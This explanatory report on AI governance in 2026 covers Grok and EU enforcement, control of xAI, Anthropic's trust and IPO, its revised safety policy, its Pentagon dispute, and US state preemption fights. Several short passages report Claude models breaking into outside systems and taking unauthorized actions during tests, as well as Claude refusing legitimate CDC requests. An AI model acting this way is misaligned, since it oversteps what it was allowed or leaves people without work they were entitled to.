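X restricted the feature on 8 January, and about a week later said that Grok would no longer edit photos on X to put real people in revealing clothes. So many governments were threatening action that it is hard to credit any one of them with these changes. A Commission spokesperson said that X had to eliminate the images entirely, not just limit them, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026).

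More than ten months later, the Commission still had not reached a decision. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports under the law without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system and that X should have included it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate service.

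The Commission's earlier case against X suggests how long this one could take. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restricted researcher access. It accepted X's proposed fixes in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

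### Who at xAI could have objected?

xAI has no known equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee, which is outside the company's management and can stop a release. Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, similar to a Delaware public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. In March 2025, it merged with X, which Musk also controlled. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026, while regulators were investigating Grok. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

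Musk runs SpaceX and held nearly 80% of its shareholder votes before the merger, according to regulatory filings from that time. That is usually enough to replace a board. If another Grok feature caused similar harm now, and SpaceX's directors wanted to switch it off but Musk did not, they could outvote him at a board meeting but might then lose their seats. Mark Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, where he holds most of the votes.

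AI safety also has a smaller place on the board's agenda now that xAI is part of SpaceX, whose directors oversee rockets, satellites and a social network as well as Grok. Other shareholders have little leverage because SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which lets large companies require investors to own up to 3% of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. At the merger valuation, 3% would be more than $37 billion of stock.

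When an owner has this much control, a company's safety standard depends heavily on what the owner wants. For most of 2025, the Grok team in charge of preventing major harms reportedly had two or three people, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. She argues that xAI removed guardrails or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value", and links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If that suspicion is correct, a board would have needed to restrain Musk even though he could replace it.

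An owner like Musk can also tighten a standard quickly, since nobody inside the company can delay the change. That makes outside pressure more important. The merger may have slightly strengthened that pressure, because the EU sets its maximum fines as a percentage of turnover, and SpaceX's turnover is much larger than xAI's was alone.

### The ban of December 2026

The July 2026 amendment also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December. The AI Office enforces it against systems whose provider also made the underlying model and against systems built into very large platforms, and Grok on X falls into both categories. Banned practices carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

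Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing its existing ones, and the Commission could have decided the X case first. But the ban should be easier to apply than the Digital Services Act, which requires the Commission to show that X assessed or managed a risk badly and so involves arguments about what belongs in a risk report. The main evidence under the ban would be what the tool produces, which investigators can test themselves.

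## Anthropic's trust and the rewriting of its safety policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company the right to choose most of its directors. At SpaceX and Meta, by contrast, directors can lose their seats if they displease one shareholder. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep up with them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, then delayed its next model in November although no promise required it to. No regulator or court had a say in either decision.

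### How the trust works

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and only stockholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that this arrangement pushes directors to put stockholders' finances first. It therefore made the trust a stockholder with no claim on earnings. The trust's special stock, called Class T, lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the terms under which the number it could elect gradually rose. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

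The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four in office in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Only Shah remains from the original five trustees, one of whom, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. None of the current four is known for AI safety research, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

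The trustees choose directors, but Anthropic's securities filing states explicitly that they have no authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The company must notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but they cannot veto those steps. If managers wanted to release the model with the 97% filter, the trustees could not forbid it. They could urge the directors they had chosen to stop the release, and replace any who refused. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but four directors who agreed with them could (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

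This works only if the trust fills its seats. Its appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. In May, another of the trust's directors resigned, and the trust had still not chosen a replacement by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. For about five months, the board therefore had three trust appointees and three other directors, with Amodei casting the deciding vote in a tie, even though the trust had the right to appoint a majority.

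### What the public offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. The trust kept its right to choose four directors, but the company's seven co-founders gained formal control over most other shareholder decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes a single Class F share held by a company the co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the general vote, including the vote for the three directors the trust does not choose. Public investors bought Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues.

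Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters. Neither they nor the public can use the board to loosen a safety standard. Suppliers of chips and computing capacity have some leverage through their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

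The trust is less secure against the founders and staff. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions as a way to correct mistakes. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. As loops observed, the charter in force before the offering contained no such override, so the mechanism was presumably in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes only on limited matters.

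If he is right, the trust could be weakest against the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. If the trustees chose directors who wanted to withdraw Anthropic's most profitable model, the people best placed to override them would include those whose wealth depended on it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their financial motive, and they might care more about safety than the trustees do. But the trust was supposed to work without anyone having to guess this about the founders.

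Management also hears about new trustees before they are appointed. The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, but they do not need its approval.

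The founders' guaranteed 50.1% of the general vote lapses once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. The trust's majority would then face no rival bloc with such a guarantee.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, and required stronger safeguards at each level. If the models advanced faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer. Under that rule, a company whose filter was stuck at 97% would have to pause training stronger models even if it kept the current one off the market.

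The early versions let the board change the policy after consulting the trust, whose consent it did not need. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of the revisions, which describes what changed but does not record who approved each one. The revisions before 2026 went in both directions:

- In October 2024, version 2.0 lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic had finished one round three days late, and argued that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do.
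- In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for automating AI research into two levels.
- In May 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard for the third safety level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier text had excluded only the most sophisticated of the state's insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

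Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It turned some other commitments into "industry-wide recommendations", including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting models from state hackers. In exchange, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. GovAI stresses that the promises Anthropic gave up concerned safeguards it had not yet built, and that it did not lower any safeguard it already had.

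Anthropic's main reason was competition. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Measuring models against the policy's thresholds had also become difficult. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". This supports Anthropic's case for replacing a rule that depended on a yes-or-no answer, but also the suspicion that Anthropic abandoned the rule just as it was about to become burdensome.

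The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board in February, so they could not have outvoted the other directors even if they had all objected. Their views are not public.

Three smaller revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the trust regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and was still the latest version in July. The trustees can now find out more about a dangerous model than they could in 2023, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause.

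Other companies also loosened their commitments. In July, Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review had found the leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which promises less than its older Preparedness Framework, fits this description. Anthropic, however, announced its rewrite publicly and gave reasons. A weaker commitment doesn't prove that a company's models became less safe, as GovAI's point about existing safeguards shows.

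### The delays of September and November

Anthropic first slowed down after Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

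On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted this, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also announced that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

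This was a surprise, because five weeks earlier Mowshowitz had taken the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is also financially awkward, because about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year from October 2026. Six weeks' worth comes to about $8 billion, although Anthropic can use the computers for other work in the meantime.

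The training delay may have only a small effect on safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a fifteenth of the delay's length. This may be partly because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and its decision did not slow its rivals. The estimate doesn't cover the delay's other purpose, which was to improve security and alignment before training a stronger model. If six weeks of that work prevents one serious escape, it will have more value than the postponement.

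### Who could have compelled either decision?

Anthropic's board had the legal authority to make or overrule both decisions, and the trust could have replaced the directors it had chosen, but outsiders had much less power.

Regulators could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary, and Delaware law leaves such choices largely to the directors of a public benefit corporation. California's attorney general could not bargain over the change as he did over OpenAI's restructuring, because Anthropic had never been a charity. SB 53 did not prevent the change, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the same day. The European Union's AI Office had no enforcement powers until August. Even now, it judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, so a company that abandons a promise might still pass.

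Nobody outside Anthropic could have required it to loosen its policy either. Rivals only gave it a commercial reason to do so. A large customer can threaten to leave, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses, but that threat gives the customer bargaining power but no authority over the company's safety policy.

No American statute specifies how good a developer's safeguards must be before it trains a model. A judge could have ordered Anthropic to delay training only if someone had first proved that the training broke a more general law, such as nuisance law. California is trying to prove that OpenAI's tests broke such a law, which will probably take years.

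A shareholder who wanted to cancel the delay would have had little chance. Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone with $2 million of its stock (fewer than 19,000 shares at the closing price on 30 November) can sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. But the PBC statute would protect the directors, and the S-1 had warned investors that the mission might lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities. The shareholder would also struggle to show any harm, because the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

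### Can a company bind itself?

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word in February. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. A promise to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to revise the promise. If the company can revise it alone, regulators and the public cannot count on the company to pause.

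Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy had always allowed revisions and included a warning that the company might loosen key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Critics answer that Anthropic should have worded the pledge as conditional if it depended on rivals' behaviour, and that most readers took it to be unconditional. The critics are right about how the pledge read, and Anthropic let people believe for more than two years that it had bound itself.

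The company's argument about consequences is harder to dismiss. Anthropic argues that if it stops and its rivals do not, its customers and researchers may move to a developer with weaker safeguards, and the dangerous model will arrive at about the same time. OpenAI used similar reasoning to defend its restructuring. The forecasters' estimate gives the argument some support, since a six-week delay by one leading developer seems to give the world very little extra time.

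But the November delay also weakens Anthropic's case, because the company slowed down alone and its investors did not punish it. Anthropic had just raised about $117 billion and had chosen when the delay would end, so the episode is weak evidence of whether it could survive an open-ended halt. It does suggest that Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as a fixed delay whenever a safeguard is not ready, with an outside evaluator to confirm each delay.

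In his November essay, Amodei proposes that governments block by law the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, except that the company could not revise the law by itself and its American competitors would have to obey it too.

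## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses

In the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, it refused to loosen its contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. The government responded by labelling Anthropic a risk to national security, and two federal courts then issued opposite rulings on whether it could.

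### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than its ordinary customers, for example to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and while they were in force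 it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei gave different reasons for restricting autonomous weapons and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The weapons argument is about the product's limits, which Anthropic should know best, and a better model might remove the problem. The surveillance argument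 is partly that the law is out of date, and a software supplier has no special authority on that question.

### From negotiation to designation

On 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include "any lawful use" terms in every contract to buy AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, were exchanging draft wording by email. Amodei also published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

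The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

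Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

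The paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page assessment of the risk Monday 2 March, Hegseth made the formal determination on Tuesday, and Anthropic received the letters on Wednesday. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### What the designations bar

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops, if there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" them. Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 supply chain law, also covers the risk that somebody will "otherwise manipulate" a product. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* calls the Section 4713 designation the broader of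 the two.

Under that designation, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went much further. Read literally, it would have stopped any cloud company that sells to the military from renting servers to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for such a ban, but he never withdrew the announcement. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the measures.

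### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation and the two announcements before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March, she temporarily blocked all three. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

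Anthropic mainly claimed that the government had punished it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. It had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Michael's assessment hurt the government's case because he had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms would have been enough to prompt the same response. Lin disagreed, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

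Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment. Unless a matter is urgent, officials must tell a company what they suspect and let it respond before they blacklist it. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed in court that it could not do either, and the government dropped the argument. Anthropic could have explained this before the designation if the Pentagon had asked.

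Finally, Lin decided that Hegseth had misused Section 3252. She read the law as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He did not explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

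Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. It also won no right to the Pentagon's business. Lin repeatedly wrote that the department could choose another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

### The appeals court ruling in Washington

Anthropic challenged the Section 4713 designation directly in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

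On 25 September, the judges upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition of a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He interpreted "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the Pentagon did not have to show malice. He also found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

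The judges knew that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that they thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later fixed the problem. In one such episode, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin had reviewed that episode and found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

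Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government cannot blacklist a supplier for "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since she had applied a different statute. But the two courts disagreed about whether a hearing would have made a difference. Lin thought it might have, while the majority treated the missing steps as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Later events give each view some support. The government abandoned its main factual claim after seeing Anthropic's evidence, but the Pentagon also reviewed the designation during the appeal and reaffirmed it, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals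 court told*.

As the majority points out, a buyer can't see everything a developer has trained into a model, and the Pentagon's tests of each new version of Claude before use can miss things. But this is true of every AI supplier, and Lin found Claude no riskier than any other "black box" model. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reasoning the Pentagon could probably designate any developer whose safety training it disliked. Anthropic argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

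### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

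For now, Lin's ruling blocks the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 designation remains in force. In practice, Anthropic can sell to the rest of the government but cannot sell its products for Pentagon work.

The two sides do not appear to have settled. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two described in Lin's ruling. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities."

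But the separation has never been complete. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software security flaws. Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos the same month. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment". Lin saw these dealings as evidence that the government did not really think Anthropic would sabotage its software. They also suggest that officials were willing to work with Anthropic when they badly wanted its models.

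### OpenAI's Pentagon deal

Hours after the Pentagon announced it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department with AI. Both companies negotiated under the same policy, since Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract.

In a memo to Anthropic's staff that day, later published by The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and accused them of telling "straight up lies" about the issues. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his description is not good evidence of how well its safeguards work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation.

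A contract of this kind also raises the question of how far the powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee extend. If a general asks for a model with fewer refusals, the committee could reasonably say that the change is a safety matter and needs its approval. OpenAI's managers could reply that the model has already passed review and that the Pentagon is only a new customer. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed the contract.

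### Who should decide what a military model may do?

The government's best argument is that military power should be under democratic control. Voters can remove a president who misuses force and Congress can restrict what the military does, but neither can remove Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying in the military's systems while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they can rely on.

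Michael gave the example of a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer with four minutes to respond to incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. A company that grants or refuses such a request is also taking part in the operation.

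Anthropic's best argument is that Claude can be too unreliable to control a weapon even when the weapon is lawful. Similarly, a manufacturer that knows a part fails at high temperatures can refuse to sell it for jet engines, even if the customer is an air force and the engine is legal. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

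The Pentagon also said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting the restrictions would have made little difference to its plans. But the two sides might have disagreed about what counts as mass surveillance. For example, searching purchased location data on a million Americans might be legal and still look like mass surveillance to Anthropic, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide the question.

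These arguments conflict less than the two sides suggested. The government can decide how to use force while a supplier decides what to sell, as long as the government can buy something comparable elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and if so, ending the contract in the ordinary way would have protected both principles. The Pentagon does have a reasonable interest in keeping an unwanted model out of its contractors' work, but Lin found that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors too. The case would be harder if only one developer had the model the military needed. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to remove its restrictions.

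### Setting a standard through purchasing

Hegseth's January order worked much like a regulation. It set one rule on permitted uses for every AI company that wanted the Pentagon's business, without a new law from Congress. Unlike most safety standards, the rule limited the restrictions a developer could impose.

How well this works depends on how much a company needs the customer. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, and investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. It could afford to lose the contract. A small developer that sold mainly to the military would probably have given in.

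The designation was meant to make refusing the Pentagon more expensive. It barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, which put Anthropic's sales to other companies at risk as well as its own contract. Hegseth tried to increase the pressure by banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but his lawyers could not defend that ban. If the full appeals court leaves the September ruling in place, other developers will know that a restriction the Pentagon dislikes could cost them its contractors' business too.

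Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the Pentagon turned to suppliers that would accept the military's terms. Anthropic's refusal affected which models the military used, but it did not legally limit surveillance or autonomous weapons. Only Congress or the courts could impose such limits on every supplier.

A government can also use its purchasing power to make standards stricter. In the example of the 97% filter, a large agency could refuse to buy the model until an outside tester confirmed that the filter stopped 99% of harmful requests. The developer might then find it cheaper to improve the filter for everyone than to maintain two versions.

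## The White House accord, the states and Congress

In its dispute with Anthropic, the federal government used its purchasing power against the company's own restrictions. It has had less success in trying to remove state restrictions on developers. Most of the states that have taken a position want stricter rules than the White House does, and Congress has not settled the question.

### Federal attempts to stop state AI laws

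In 2025, House Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That November, House leaders considered attaching a similar measure to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*), but Congress passed the bill without it.

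President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. An order cannot displace a state law by itself, so this one told federal agencies to pressure the states. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue them. Agencies could deny some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to look into a national disclosure standard that would override state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

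The agencies can start all this without Congress, but they can't get far on the president's authority alone. The Justice Department could challenge SB 53 in court as conflicting with federal law, but Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Without a conflicting federal law, the department would have to argue from the Constitution, for example that California is placing too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. The administration can withhold grants only on conditions that Congress has allowed, and a rich state might decide that its AI law is worth more than the money.

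The FCC has a similar problem. It can override local rules that effectively prevent companies from building telecoms networks. In December 2025, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, wrote that this power does not extend to "decisions made by software". If it did, they argued, the FCC could regulate the entire economy.

A year after the order, SB 53 was still in force and New York's RAISE Act was about to take effect. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for preemption again in March 2026, arguing that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. The renewed request suggests that the order had not been enough.

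### What the attorneys general asked for

In September 2026, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI. Letitia James of New York led the group, and both officials who had negotiated OpenAI's restructuring, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, joined it. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists their five demands:

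- federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts in model safety and using consistent benchmarks;
- government investigations of incidents, with public findings;
- experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions without having to maximise profit;
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

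The third demand resembles the mission-only rule that California and Delaware had already obtained from OpenAI. By making the first, the attorneys general acknowledged that states can't easily do what it asks for. They can sue after an attack like the one on Hugging Face but have no laboratory for testing models beforehand. According to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026), they wrote that they were using existing state laws to hold developers accountable, but that federal oversight was urgently needed to prevent future disasters. They also noted that OpenAI's head of global affairs had called for mandatory national rules.

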